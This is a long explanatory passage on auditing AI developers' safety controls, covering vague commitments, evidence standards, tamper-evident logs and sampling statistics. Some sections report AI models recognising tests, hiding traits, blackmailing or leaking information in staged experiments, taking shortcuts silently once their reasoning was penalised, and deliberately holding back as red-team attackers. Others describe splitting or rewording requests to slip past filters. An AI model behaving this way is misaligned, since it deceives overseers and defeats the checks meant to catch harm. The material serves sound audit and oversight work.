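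Promises to act are harder to test. If a developer says it will pause development when a model becomes too dangerous, the auditor can check whether it has defined "too dangerous", whether a named person has the authority to order a pause, and whether the company has kept similar promises before. Often, though, the developer has made no firm promise. Most of the twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing. A developer that says it "may consider" pausing does not break its word if it never pauses, so the auditor should report that the statement contains no commitment rather than list it as a commitment kept.

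Other promises are firm but vague in scope. OpenAI's safety framework commits the company to publishing test results for "major deployments". Samadi gave this commitment three points out of four for scope, because OpenAI partly decides for itself which deployments are major. An auditor could ask for a list of every deployment in the period, with the date on which OpenAI classified each one. The auditor should ask about any deployment that was classified as minor after its test results came in.

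"Industry standard" can refer to a published standard, in which case the developer should name the edition and clause. It can also mean whatever other companies do, which may be a low bar. The twelve frameworks scored between 8 and 34 percent, with a median of 18, when measured against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Several developers also judge their risks relative to their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any of them breaking a commitment.

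To make "robust" testable, the developer has to say who attacked the control, how skilled they were, how long they had and how often they succeeded. An auditor can check a claim like "Ten experienced testers spent 40 hours each on the filter and got three dangerous answers." If the developer cannot supply these details, the auditor should leave the word "robust" out of the conclusion.

### When a finding about one part passes for a finding about the company

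An auditor can test a precise claim correctly and still mislead readers who take the result as a verdict on the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

*Portfolio blindness* is auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. Developers also run preview versions for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Suppose the auditor confirms that the filter blocks weapons instructions on the public chatbot, but the developer also sells the same model to businesses with the filter switched off. The finding is true, but someone could still get the instructions through a business account.

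*Configuration drift* happens when the model stays the same but the settings around it change. An auditor might test the filter in March and find that it blocks 99.4 percent of dangerous requests. In May, after complaints from chemistry students, the developer makes the filter less sensitive, so the March result may no longer hold. The same problem occurs if the auditor tests a trial copy of the system without confirming that its settings match those of the public version.

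*Non-compositional safety and security* means that parts which are safe separately can be unsafe together. If the filter judges one message at a time, a user could split a forbidden request into ten innocent-looking questions and spread them over several chats. The user would end up with the instructions even though the filter judged each message correctly. Testing a model without its controls can also make the company look worse than it is, because a model with dangerous abilities may pose little risk inside strong controls.

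*Boundary mismatch* occurs when a company protects its product well but its secrets poorly. The chatbot might have excellent passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring while the model's weights are stored on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filter or the account reviews. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

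They propose making the whole company the main unit of analysis, including its hardware and the way it makes decisions. That would be better where someone can afford it, but the two most thorough of their four assurance levels are not yet feasible, so many audits will remain narrow for some time. A narrow audit is harmless as long as its result is always reported with its subject, period and conditions. "The classifier on the public chatbot passed in March" is safe to publish, but "our safeguards passed an independent audit" leaves room for all four errors. The auditor can also ask for a list of every product that runs the model and state how many the audit covered.

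### Scoring developers' promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. To make these testable, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original text and wrote criteria for scoring each one. One commitment was to empower "trust and safety teams". To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, which only Google and Inflection did.

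A company got a point if its own public documents, as of December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the others without publishing evidence. Most companies scored zero for protecting model weights, for example, which might reflect bad security or just a reasonable reluctance to describe it. It would take someone with inside access, such as an auditor, to tell which.

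The average for weight security is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give it as 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their results. The difference comes from one company, Palantir, which has 0 percent in the text and 100 percent in the table of scores. Readers can trace the discrepancy only because the researchers published every individual score, and it would be good for auditors to do the same.

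The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. Half of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images and generally got these points automatically. The eight that did averaged 84 percent. This is the population problem again, since a claim about every member of an empty group is true but uninformative.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6 percent before discussing the rest. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which seems generous. About half of the possible points were awarded, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments. A company and its critics are unlikely to agree more often than two people who wrote the criteria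 together.

Companies judged their own compliance more leniently than the researchers did, and Meta and Salesforce each cited real actions but claimed credit for something else. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its program that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

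The choice of criteria can affect a score more than the choice of company. OpenAI scored 83 percent on the White House commitments but 33 percent in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and Anthropic scored 80 and 34 percent. The White House study gave a full point for meeting a minimum standard. The framework study used 65 weighted criteria with deliberately high standards, each scored from 0 to 100 percent. It assessed only one document per company and gave less credit for "may" than for "will". Neither percentage measures how safe a company is, and the framework study did not check whether the processes companies described were any good.

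Samadi partly addresses this problem by giving two separate verdicts. One is a score for how well a document supports its claim, based on eight weighted categories, each marked from 0 to 4. The other is a rating of high, medium or low confidence in the evidence for the claim, depending on how much outsiders can inspect or have tested. A developer that carefully explains a test but keeps the results secret could get a good score and a low confidence rating.

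## Gathering evidence and judging its weight

The chatbot's auditor could begin by asking the head of the review team whether a trained reviewer reads every flagged conversation within 24 hours. The answer will probably be yes, and it may be true. But under ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, a financial auditor can't normally conclude that a control operates effectively just because someone said so. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, publishes its own edition, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023). It concerns company accounts, but much of it is about how far to trust records and people, which an AI auditor also has to decide.

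*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, NIST's 2022 guide for security assessors, describes three methods. Assessors *examine* documents, mechanisms or activities, *interview* people, and *test* things by operating them under set conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. The accountants' longer list separates watching people work from reading their records, and adds doing the work again. Together, the two lists give an auditor of AI controls five main ways to obtain evidence.

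### Asking, inspecting, watching, repeating and testing

Asking people takes little effort, and it is often the only way to find out how a control works in practice. A reviewer might mention that the queue overflows every Monday, or that engineers switched the filter off for a weekend in April. Interviews are less useful for confirming that a control works, because people may describe the procedure as written or not know what happens. It helps to ask the head of the team and someone on the night shift the same question separately, because ISA 500 requires the auditor to investigate further if their answers conflict. A refusal can also be evidence, for instance if managers will not put in writing what they said in a meeting.

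Inspecting records lets the auditor cover all six months, including days when staff weren't expecting an auditor. But a record shows only what a person or system entered. A tick beside an account in the review log shows that somebody clicked a button, but a reviewer facing a deadline could have clicked before reading, or without reading at all.

Watching a reviewer for an afternoon would show whether the screen displays the whole conversation. But IAASA's edition points out that this evidence covers only that afternoon, and that people may work differently when watched. A reviewer who normally spends ten seconds on an account may well spend ten minutes when an auditor is sitting beside them. The auditor can check for this by comparing review times on the day of the visit with those in the weeks before. A large difference would be useful evidence that the reviewer doesn't normally work the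 way the auditor saw.

Accountants call repeating the procedure *reperformance*. The auditor takes some closed accounts, reads the conversations, decides what to do about each account, and only then looks at what the reviewer decided. This can uncover bad decisions that look normal in the log. The auditor should see only what the reviewer saw at the time, because a dangerous user is easier to recognise once the outcome is known. However, reperformance repeats any fault in the instructions. If reviewers are instructed to ignore questions about fertiliser, an auditor following the same instructions will ignore them too. Running old requests through the filter again has a similar limit, because it can show that the filter gives the same answer twice but not that the answer was right.

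To test independently, the auditor creates new cases with known right answers. They might send the filter disguised requests for weapons instructions, or open accounts that ought to trigger a flag and time the review. This is usually the best evidence that a control works, but it covers only the tricks the auditor thought of and the days they tried them. The results can also be misleading if the developer knows which accounts belong to the auditor, because staff can give those accounts special care.

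Written audit programmes often leave out this last method. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives six steps for auditing controls on what users send to a model. The auditor checks that the developer has documented the controls, put them in place, attacked them regularly, acted on the findings, monitored the results and reassessed them. None of the steps involves the auditor attacking the controls, so an auditor could complete all six and still rely on the developer's account of how many attacks got through.

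The cheapest method that will do depends on how strong the claim is. For the chatbot, the minimum would be roughly as follows.

| Claim | Weakest evidence that would do: account reviews | Weakest evidence that would do: weapons filter |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | A dated, approved copy of the procedure | A dated, approved list of what the filter should block |
| The control is well designed | The auditor's own comparison of the 24-hour limit with how fast a user could do harm | The auditor's own search for routes to the model that bypass the filter |
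| The control is in place | Watching one flagged account reach a reviewer | One test request that the filter blocks on the public chatbot |
| The control operates | Flags matched to reviews for the whole period, and some conversations read again | A complete history of the filter's settings and outages for the whole period |
| The control achieves its aim | Planted accounts that the reviewers cannot recognise | New attacks that the filter's builders have not seen |
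| The remaining risk is acceptable | Results from the planted accounts, an estimate of the harm that gets through, and a justified limit | Results from the attacks, an estimate of the harm that gets through, and a justified limit |

Interviews appear nowhere in the table. They are still worth doing early, because they show the auditor where to look.

### Relevance, reliability and sufficiency

ISA 500 requires "sufficient appropriate" evidence. *Sufficiency* is the quantity of evidence, and *appropriateness* is its quality, which consists of *relevance* (whether the evidence bears on the claim) and *reliability* (whether the auditor can trust it).

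Reliable evidence can still be irrelevant, often because the auditor checked the wrong records. In the standard's example, checking the debts in a company's books can reveal some that are overstated or don't exist, but an auditor who suspects that debts were left out must look elsewhere, such as at unpaid invoices. Similarly, an auditor can't find the dangerous requests that the filter missed by checking the ones it blocked.

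By the standard's rules of thumb, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from an independent source outside the company, if the auditor obtained it directly, if it is in writing, and if it is an original rather than a copy. Evidence from inside the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over how staff produce and keep it. All of these rules have exceptions. For example, IAASA's edition notes that evidence from an outside source may be unreliable if the source doesn't know enough about the subject.

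It isn't always obvious whether a source is independent. Suppose the developer hands over a favorable report from a security firm it hired to attack the filter. The report came from outside, but under ISA 500 the firm would probably count as a "management's expert", meaning an expert whose work the company uses. The auditor then has to consider how competent and objective the firm is and understand what it did. Here, that means finding out which attacks the firm tried, whether the developer chose them, and whether the firm wrote any earlier reports that the developer withheld.

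How much evidence is enough depends on the risk and on the quality of the evidence. Poor evidence may never be enough, however much of it there is. If reviewers tick the box without reading, 12,000 ticks are no better than 100. Agreement between different kinds of evidence is worth more than volume. A staff rota, the building's entry records and the review log could each be wrong, but if all three show a reviewer at work on Sunday, March 8, the reviewer was probably there. If the rota shows nobody on duty that Sunday but the log shows 66 completed reviews, the auditor has to find out why before relying on either.

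The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising its audit evidence standard, ISA 500, and aims to finish in the last quarter of 2027. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would change the definition of audit evidence to suit digital records and strengthen the requirements for judging relevance and reliability. IAASB chose general principles over rules for particular technologies. This should keep the standard useful as technology changes, but auditors of AI companies will still have to decide for themselves what makes evidence such as a log of model outputs reliable.

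### Checking that logs are complete and unaltered

Most of the evidence about the chatbot comes from the developer's own systems. ISA 500 requires auditors to evaluate whether such information is reliable enough and, where necessary, to obtain evidence that it is complete and accurate. It also says that a test is less reliable if the auditor picks cases from an incomplete list.

The auditor first needs to establish where the review log comes from. Whoever prepared a spreadsheet that arrives by email may have filtered out test accounts, duplicates or embarrassing cases. Ideally, the auditor runs the search on the original system, or at least watches someone run it and keeps a copy of the exact query.

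The auditor can then compare the log with other records of the same events. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that auditors check a developer's list of models against the training logs, the stores of model designs and the systems that release models to users. A model that appears in the training logs but not on the list needs an explanation. For account reviews, the obvious comparison is with the classifier's record of flags. If both records come from the same database, though, one deletion could remove an account from both. Emails to suspended users, or invoices from a company that supplies reviewers, would be harder to alter or delete.

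Auditors can also test claims with simple arithmetic. If a careful review takes ten minutes, 12,000 reviews take 2,000 hours. Over 26 weeks, that is about 77 hours a week, or two full-time jobs. If the payroll shows one reviewer working mornings, either the reviews were much shorter or many did not happen. Accountants call this an *analytical procedure*, a check on whether figures that should be related are. It can't show what went wrong, but it is quick and hard for a developer to anticipate.

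Gaps in the log are another clue. If the system numbers flags in order and the log jumps from 7,301 to 7,340, the auditor should ask about the 38 in between. For a more direct check, the auditor can plant accounts, note exactly when each one breaks the rules, and later look for them in the log. If one is missing, or its flag time is three hours late, the log is unreliable for real accounts too.

None of this rules out later editing, for which engineers use a *hash*, a short code computed from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data almost certainly changes the hash. In a *hash chain*, the system computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

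hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its hash and H is the function that computes it. If someone alters entry 5,000, its hash changes and so does every hash after it. The developer could still alter the entry and recompute the rest of the chain, so someone outside the company needs to receive the latest hash regularly, perhaps every day. The auditor can then recompute the chain and compare it with the hashes the outsider holds.

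A matching hash chain proves that nobody changed the entries after the outsider received the hash. The entries may still have been false from the start, for example if a reviewer recorded a decision without reading the conversation.

The auditor also has to make sure the records are kept. ISA 500 notes that electronic information may become irretrievable after a time, and that the auditor may need to ask the company to retain it. The auditor should make that request before the period under examination begins, so if an audit in July will cover January, the request should be made before January.

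### Fabricated and copied evidence

Some evidence is false from the start. In a well-documented case from Gujarat, auditors' false reports on polluting plants would have looked accurate if technicians had not repeated the measurements.

A more recent dispute concerns Delve, a startup whose software helps companies prepare for audits such as SOC 2, in which an independent firm reports on a company's security controls. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver accused the startup in *Delve* (2026) of faking compliance and misleading hundreds of customers. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations include audit conclusions written before the observation period ended and controls marked as effective without supporting evidence.

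Delve denies this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that standard wording is normal in this kind of work. In a second statement, it says that it does not fake evidence. These allegations should not count as a proven case of fabrication.

They do suggest what an auditor should look for. Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing*, a newsletter article, repeats DeepDelver's count that 493 of 494 leaked reports shared an identical piece of text. That alone proves little, since two honest reports may well describe the same test in the same words. Identical results would be much harder to explain, particularly if they included the same typing mistake. Dates can be even stronger evidence. If a report covering January to June was completed in March, nobody can have tested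 the last three months.

The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of model developers to obtain existing reports, including SOC 2 reports. Reusing these reports saves time, but the auditor inherits any faults in them. A sensible precaution is to write directly to the firm named on the report to confirm that it signed it and ask what it tested. The auditor can also repeat a few of the tests.

### What a model's behaviour cannot show

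Everything so far would also apply to auditing a bank or a chemical plant. AI models add a difficulty of their own, which is that they may behave differently because they are being tested.

A behavioural test can prove that an ability or a fault is present. If the chatbot gives a tester working instructions for a weapon, the test has shown that it can do so. A clean result is harder to interpret, because a model that hides a trait during testing produces the same record as a model that never had the trait. Even a carefully kept record cannot show which kind of model was tested. This is the central argument of *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which is also the source of the idea of a "fragile" safety claim.

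How much weight a clean test result deserves depends on how well a model could hide the trait being tested for. If it hid the trait perfectly, a clean result would be equally likely with or without the trait and should not change anyone's opinion. If it had a 10 percent chance of revealing the trait in each test, 20 independent tests would catch it about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). But the tests would probably not be independent, because a model that recognises one test is likely to recognise others built in the same way, so 20 similar tests might provide little more evidence than one.

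There is some evidence that models recognise tests. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Lynch, Wright and colleagues (*Agentic misalignment*, 2025) that gave models from several developers a goal conflicting with the interests of the company they were working for. Some models resorted to blackmail or leaked information, and models could distinguish a test from real use. An auditor can make tests look more like ordinary work, for example by mixing them into copies of real conversations. This should help, though the auditor can't be sure the disguise has worked.

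The argument applies to a fairly small group of claims. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as enough to show that a model has an ability, or to measure its bias and its resistance to specified attacks, but not to show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive. In the running example, the weapons filter is a small classifier and there is no apparent reason to expect it to deceive, so ordinary attacks are a fair test of it. The argument would apply to a claim that the chatbot behind the filter would never help a user to evade it.

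They also argue that governments are asking for proof nobody can yet supply. They compared the access that 21 laws and other policy documents seem to assume with the access outside evaluators could usually get in 2024 and 2025. That access wasn't enough for every claim in any of the seven documents they examined most closely. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because they checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text. It also predates the arrangements that put assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026. Those may have narrowed the gap, though assessors working inside a company don't necessarily have permission to experiment on a model's weights.

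The reasoning that a model writes before it answers may reveal a plan to cheat, which seems to offer a way around the problem, but training can make this evidence unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

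The model had become more likely to take a shortcut without mentioning it, so its reasoning was a worse guide to its behaviour than before, although anyone who counted only the open admissions would have reported a large improvement. An auditor who wants to rely on written reasoning therefore needs a way to detect shortcuts that does not depend on the model's own account, and should also find out whether training rewarded or punished what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's policy is not to penalise what its models write there, and it gave this run as an example of why. The penalty in this run was accidental, so an auditor who asked only about the policy could have missed it. It would be safer to inspect the settings of the training runs.

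### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose supplementing behavioural tests with evidence from a model's internal workings. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called *activations*, and researchers can look for patterns in them that accompany lying, refusing or recognising a dangerous request. In one result they cite, a model's internal signal that it was going to refuse dropped sharply partway through its reasoning, a change that nobody could have seen by reading only the answer.

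Their proposal combines three techniques. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to predict something from the model's activations, such as whether the model ought to refuse a request. *Activation patching* alters or disables parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, which helps to show that a part causes the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. The third technique compares the model before and after safety training to check that the relevant pattern appeared during that training. Any of the three could mislead, so they are combined in the hope that all three will rarely mislead in the same direction.

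In one proposed pilot, an outside body sets minimum scores in advance. The auditor repeats the developer's analysis inside a secure computing environment, running tests on the weights without being able to copy them. The computing budget is fixed beforehand, at perhaps one day on a single advanced chip, so that the auditor can't keep running analyses until one produces a finding. The auditor then publishes the outcome even if it doesn't support the developer's results, a rule that would be useful in any audit.

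In the best results cited for probes, they caught between 95 and 99 percent of deceptive answers in realistic staged scenarios, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Most alarms could still be false in ordinary use if deception is rare. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100,000 answers are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 percent of them finds 95, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are real. Researchers also have to train probes on examples of deception they already have, and deception by a model with a real hidden objective might not resemble those examples.

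Another result comes from a game in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for studying the model's internals did much better than a team that, as Seth and Sankarapu describe it, had neither the tools nor access to the data. This is encouraging, but the lack of data may explain part of the difference.

The techniques also have more basic limits. Models represent more concepts in their activations than they have separate places to store them, so a single part of a model may be involved in many unrelated concepts. A probe can therefore give the same result every time without identifying what causes the behaviour. A developer could also train a model to produce the pattern that the auditor's probe detects. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace one kind of fragile evidence with another that only looks more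 scientific.

Scale is another obstacle. They think auditors could already run probes and limited patching securely on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but that full patching on models with more than 405 billion is still out of reach. The pilot would also start with an easier problem than the one that motivates it, which is showing that a model has no hidden objective. Its sample claim is that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons, and an auditor can already test that fairly well by asking the model for such help. If the pilot fails, they think governments should ask developers to prove narrower claims rather than accept weaker evidence.

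An auditor of controls can sometimes replace the claim that a model has no wish to escape its test environment with the claim that the environment would hold if the model tried. The auditor can test the second claim directly by attacking the environment's locks, permissions and monitoring. The model's motives still matter if the auditor uses the model itself as the attacker, since a model that deliberately held back would make the environment look stronger than it is. Using human attackers or several unrelated models would reduce this risk.

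## Testing whether the control operates and works

Even with reliable records, the auditor needs three tests. A *design test* checks whether the control could work as described, an *operation test* checks whether it ran that way throughout the period, and an *effect test* checks whether it stops the harm. A control can pass the first two and fail the third. Suppose the auditor plants 40 accounts that plainly break the chatbot's rules on weapons. The reviewers open all 40 within the 24-hour deadline but clear nine of them, so nine dangerous users would still have had access.

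The design test that takes the least work is a *walkthrough*, in which the auditor follows one case from start to finish. They might pick an account that the classifier flagged late on a Saturday night and trace it through the queue, the reviewer's screen, the decision and the suspension. At each step they ask what would happen if someone were ill or a system were down. An awkward case like this is more useful than a typical one. The auditor might find, for instance, that suspended users can keep chatting until they log out, so even a perfect reviewer would act too late. One case is enough to find a flaw like that because the flaw affects every case, but the auditor needs many more to find out how often reviewers were late.

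### Sampling the account reviews

Suppose the auditor picks 59 of the 12,000 flags at random, finds the matching reviews, and none is late. If 5 percent of all reviews had been late, each pick would have had a 95 percent chance of being on time. The chance of 59 on-time reviews in a row would have been

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

or just under one in twenty. At any higher rate of lateness, a clean sample would be less likely still. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the late rate is below 5 percent. Fifty-nine is the smallest sample that will do, because with 58 the chance is slightly above one in twenty.

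The "95 percent" means that an auditor who always uses this method will wrongly clear a developer with a 5 percent late rate about one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this developer's late rate is below 5 percent, because that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

Five percent of 12,000 is 600 late reviews, so a clean sample of 59 does not come close to proving that every review was on time. If only one review were late, the auditor would have to check 11,400 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. A computer can compare all 12,000 pairs of times in seconds, so if the times in the log are reliable, there is no need to sample for lateness. Sampling is for work that takes a person, such as rereading conversations to judge the decisions or tracing the logged times back to some other record. The arithmetic is the same for bad decisions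 as for late reviews.

If one of the 59 reviews is late, the auditor needs to find the late rate *p* at which a sample with no more than one late review would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)⁵⁹ + 59p(1 − p)⁵⁸ = 0.05

The answer is about 7.8 percent. With two late reviews, it would be about 10.3 percent.

An auditor who wanted to allow for one late review and still conclude that fewer than 5 percent of reviews were late should have planned a sample of 93. Checking another 34 after finding the late review gives the developer a second chance to pass, so a developer with a late rate of exactly 5 percent would pass about 7.5 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore decide on the sample size, and on what to do about a deviation, before drawing the sample. They should also ask why the review was late, because a queue that stops on every public holiday is a bigger worry than a reviewer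 who went home sick.

For samples with no failures there is a shortcut, the *rule of three*. If *n* cases contain no failure, the highest failure rate *p* that the auditor can't rule out at 95 percent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

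Three hundred tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below about 0.1 percent. Lowering the claimed limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

The calculation is valid only if the 59 reviews are chosen at random, rather than picked by the developer. Even a random sample can easily miss a short breakdown. A weekend outage of the review queue would affect about 132 accounts, or 1.1 percent of the total, and a sample of 59 would have a 52 percent chance of including none of them. The developer's claim expressly covers weekends, holidays and outages, so the auditor should sample those separately.

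### Requests the classifier never flagged

No sample of flagged accounts, however large, will include the dangerous requests that the classifier missed. Reading unflagged conversations at random is a poor way to find them. Suppose the chatbot had 10 million unflagged conversations in the six months, and 200 of them contained weapons instructions. A random sample of 3,000 would have about a 6 percent chance of including one or more. If the sample contained none, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.1 percent, which still allows for almost 10,000 dangerous conversations.

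The auditor can search more effectively where misses are likely, either by reading conversations that the classifier scored just below the level for a flag or by running a different detector over everything and reading what it picks out. If the other detector finds 50 dangerous conversations and the classifier flagged 40 of them, the classifier may be catching roughly 80 percent of dangerous conversations. That estimate is probably too high, since both detectors are likely to catch the obvious requests and miss the well-disguised ones. Outside reports, such as user complaints or police enquiries, can reveal dangerous conversations that both detectors missed.

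The auditor's own test requests will expose misses too, but only among the kinds of request the auditor thought to send.

### Attackers do not choose at random

If the auditor sends 300 randomly chosen dangerous requests and the filter blocks them all, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1 percent, which is just good enough for the developer's claim. But small chances add up over repeated tries, as in the earlier example of a person who tries 20 wordings. Someone who makes 500 independent tries at 1 percent each will succeed at least once with probability

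1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A program could make 500 tries in minutes, though someone who keeps repeating one bad idea will do worse than the formula predicts.

The failure rate also depends on who is using the product. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare AI failures, aims to estimate the chance of a safety violation per turn of conversation when a given fraction of users are adversarial. If one turn in 1,000 comes from an attacker and 1 percent of attackers' turns succeed, the overall rate is one in 100,000. If the number of attackers' turns doubles, the rate roughly doubles, even though the filter hasn't changed. A developer that reports a low rate across all traffic may therefore just have had few attackers so far.

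*SCARCE* points out that random testing for failures this rare would take too many conversations with a language model. The paper draws on multilevel splitting, a technique that estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If one conversation in 100 gets somewhat close to a violation, one in 100 of those gets very close, and one in 100 of those goes all the way, the overall chance is one in a million, and each step is common enough to measure. The difficulty is defining "close". *SCARCE* uses another AI model, a safety judge, to measure this, so the judge's accuracy limits the accuracy of the estimate.

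Skilled attackers search for the filter's weakest point and adapt to its responses, which random sampling cannot do. Their results are best expressed as the effort needed for each success. The ten testers mentioned earlier spent 40 hours each and got three dangerous answers in total, or about one per 133 hours. This average can mislead, because the first success might have come in the second hour, and once one person has found a way through, they can tell everyone else. If the testers find nothing, the auditor has learned only that these people, with this access, did not succeed in this much time. It also matters whether the testers could see why the filter had refused them.

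The testers should also face the account reviews. A person who needs 133 hours to get past the filter will probably set off many flags, and a careful reviewer could suspend them long before they succeed. With ten-second reviews, they might be left alone for the whole 133 hours. Testing the filter on accounts that nobody reviews would not measure the effect of the reviews, and would make the two controls together look weaker than they are if the reviewers are effective.

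### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so the number of tries matters even when nobody is attacking the chatbot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model tried each question six times. The researchers used the results to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would be right on all of 16 tries, four at each version in a family.

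The five best models got 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 85.8 percent when all 16 tries had to be right. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was behind GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 had to be right (63.0 percent against 92.4). Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these models would presumably do better on ordinary easy questions.

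If Astra's tries had been independent, its 97.8 percent success rate on a single try would have given it a 0.978¹⁶, or about 70 percent, chance of getting all 16 right. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

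An auditor testing a filter has to repeat requests to find blocks that work only some of the time, and reword them to find fixed gaps. In one of the families, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but had little trouble with the other three. A test with 75 ideas in four wordings each is therefore different from a test with 300 ideas, though a developer could truthfully describe either as 300 requests. Fixed gaps are the more serious problem for a weapons filter, because a request that gets through once will get through every time, for anyone who has a copy of it.

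### Failures too rare to test for

Some harms are so bad that a failure rate of 1 percent, or even one in a million, would be too high. Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft, where a common requirement for critical systems was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much testing it would take to show that software was this reliable. They assumed that failures occur at random at a constant rate, and that the assessor starts out knowing nothing about what the rate is. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time *t* without failure is then

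t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If *t* equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor would first have to observe a billion, which is about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once would reduce the time needed, but not nearly enough.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem either. Littlewood and Strigini looked at test data from a command and control system whose engineers had corrected faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up first, so each later fix tends to remove a rarer one. A fix can also introduce a new fault. If the chatbot's developer patches the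 filter after every successful attack, the clean results from before the patch are weaker evidence about the patched filter, and rerunning the same 300 requests would mostly confirm that the patch worked on those requests.

A developer's good record doesn't help much either. Under similar assumptions, if the developer's last five filters all met the target, the chance that the next one will is 6/7, or about 86 percent. Littlewood and Strigini also stress that test results apply to real use only if the tests represent it, which is hard to achieve for a filter when attackers keep changing their methods.

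Computing has since become much cheaper, and a developer can now run millions of automated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulation had made very extensive testing feasible, but thought their basic message still held. They argued that with that much testing, other doubts matter more, such as whether the system that runs and marks the tests is trustworthy. For a chatbot, the marker is often another AI model. If that model can't recognise a certain kind of dangerous answer, running more tests won't help find it. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that people had credited them with fixed numerical limits on what testing can prove, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing somebody can pay for.

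*Conservative Bayesian inference*, to which both Littlewood and Strigini have contributed, is a partial answer to the problem. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a full set of beliefs about how likely each possible failure rate is, then updates them with the test results. Few assessors can justify beliefs that detailed. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that in the conservative version, the assessor states only the few beliefs they have evidence for, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic full set of beliefs that fits them.

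Suppose the auditor needs the filter's failure rate to be at most 1 percent. From the design and the developer's earlier work, they are 50 percent confident that it is no more than 0.1 percent, and they have no further beliefs about it. The most pessimistic assumption is that a good filter fails exactly 0.1 percent of the time and a bad one only just over 1 percent, because that makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After 300 independent tests with no failure, the auditor's confidence that the filter meets the requirement is at least

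0.5 × 0.999³⁰⁰ / (0.5 × 0.999³⁰⁰ + 0.5 × 0.99³⁰⁰) ≈ 0.94

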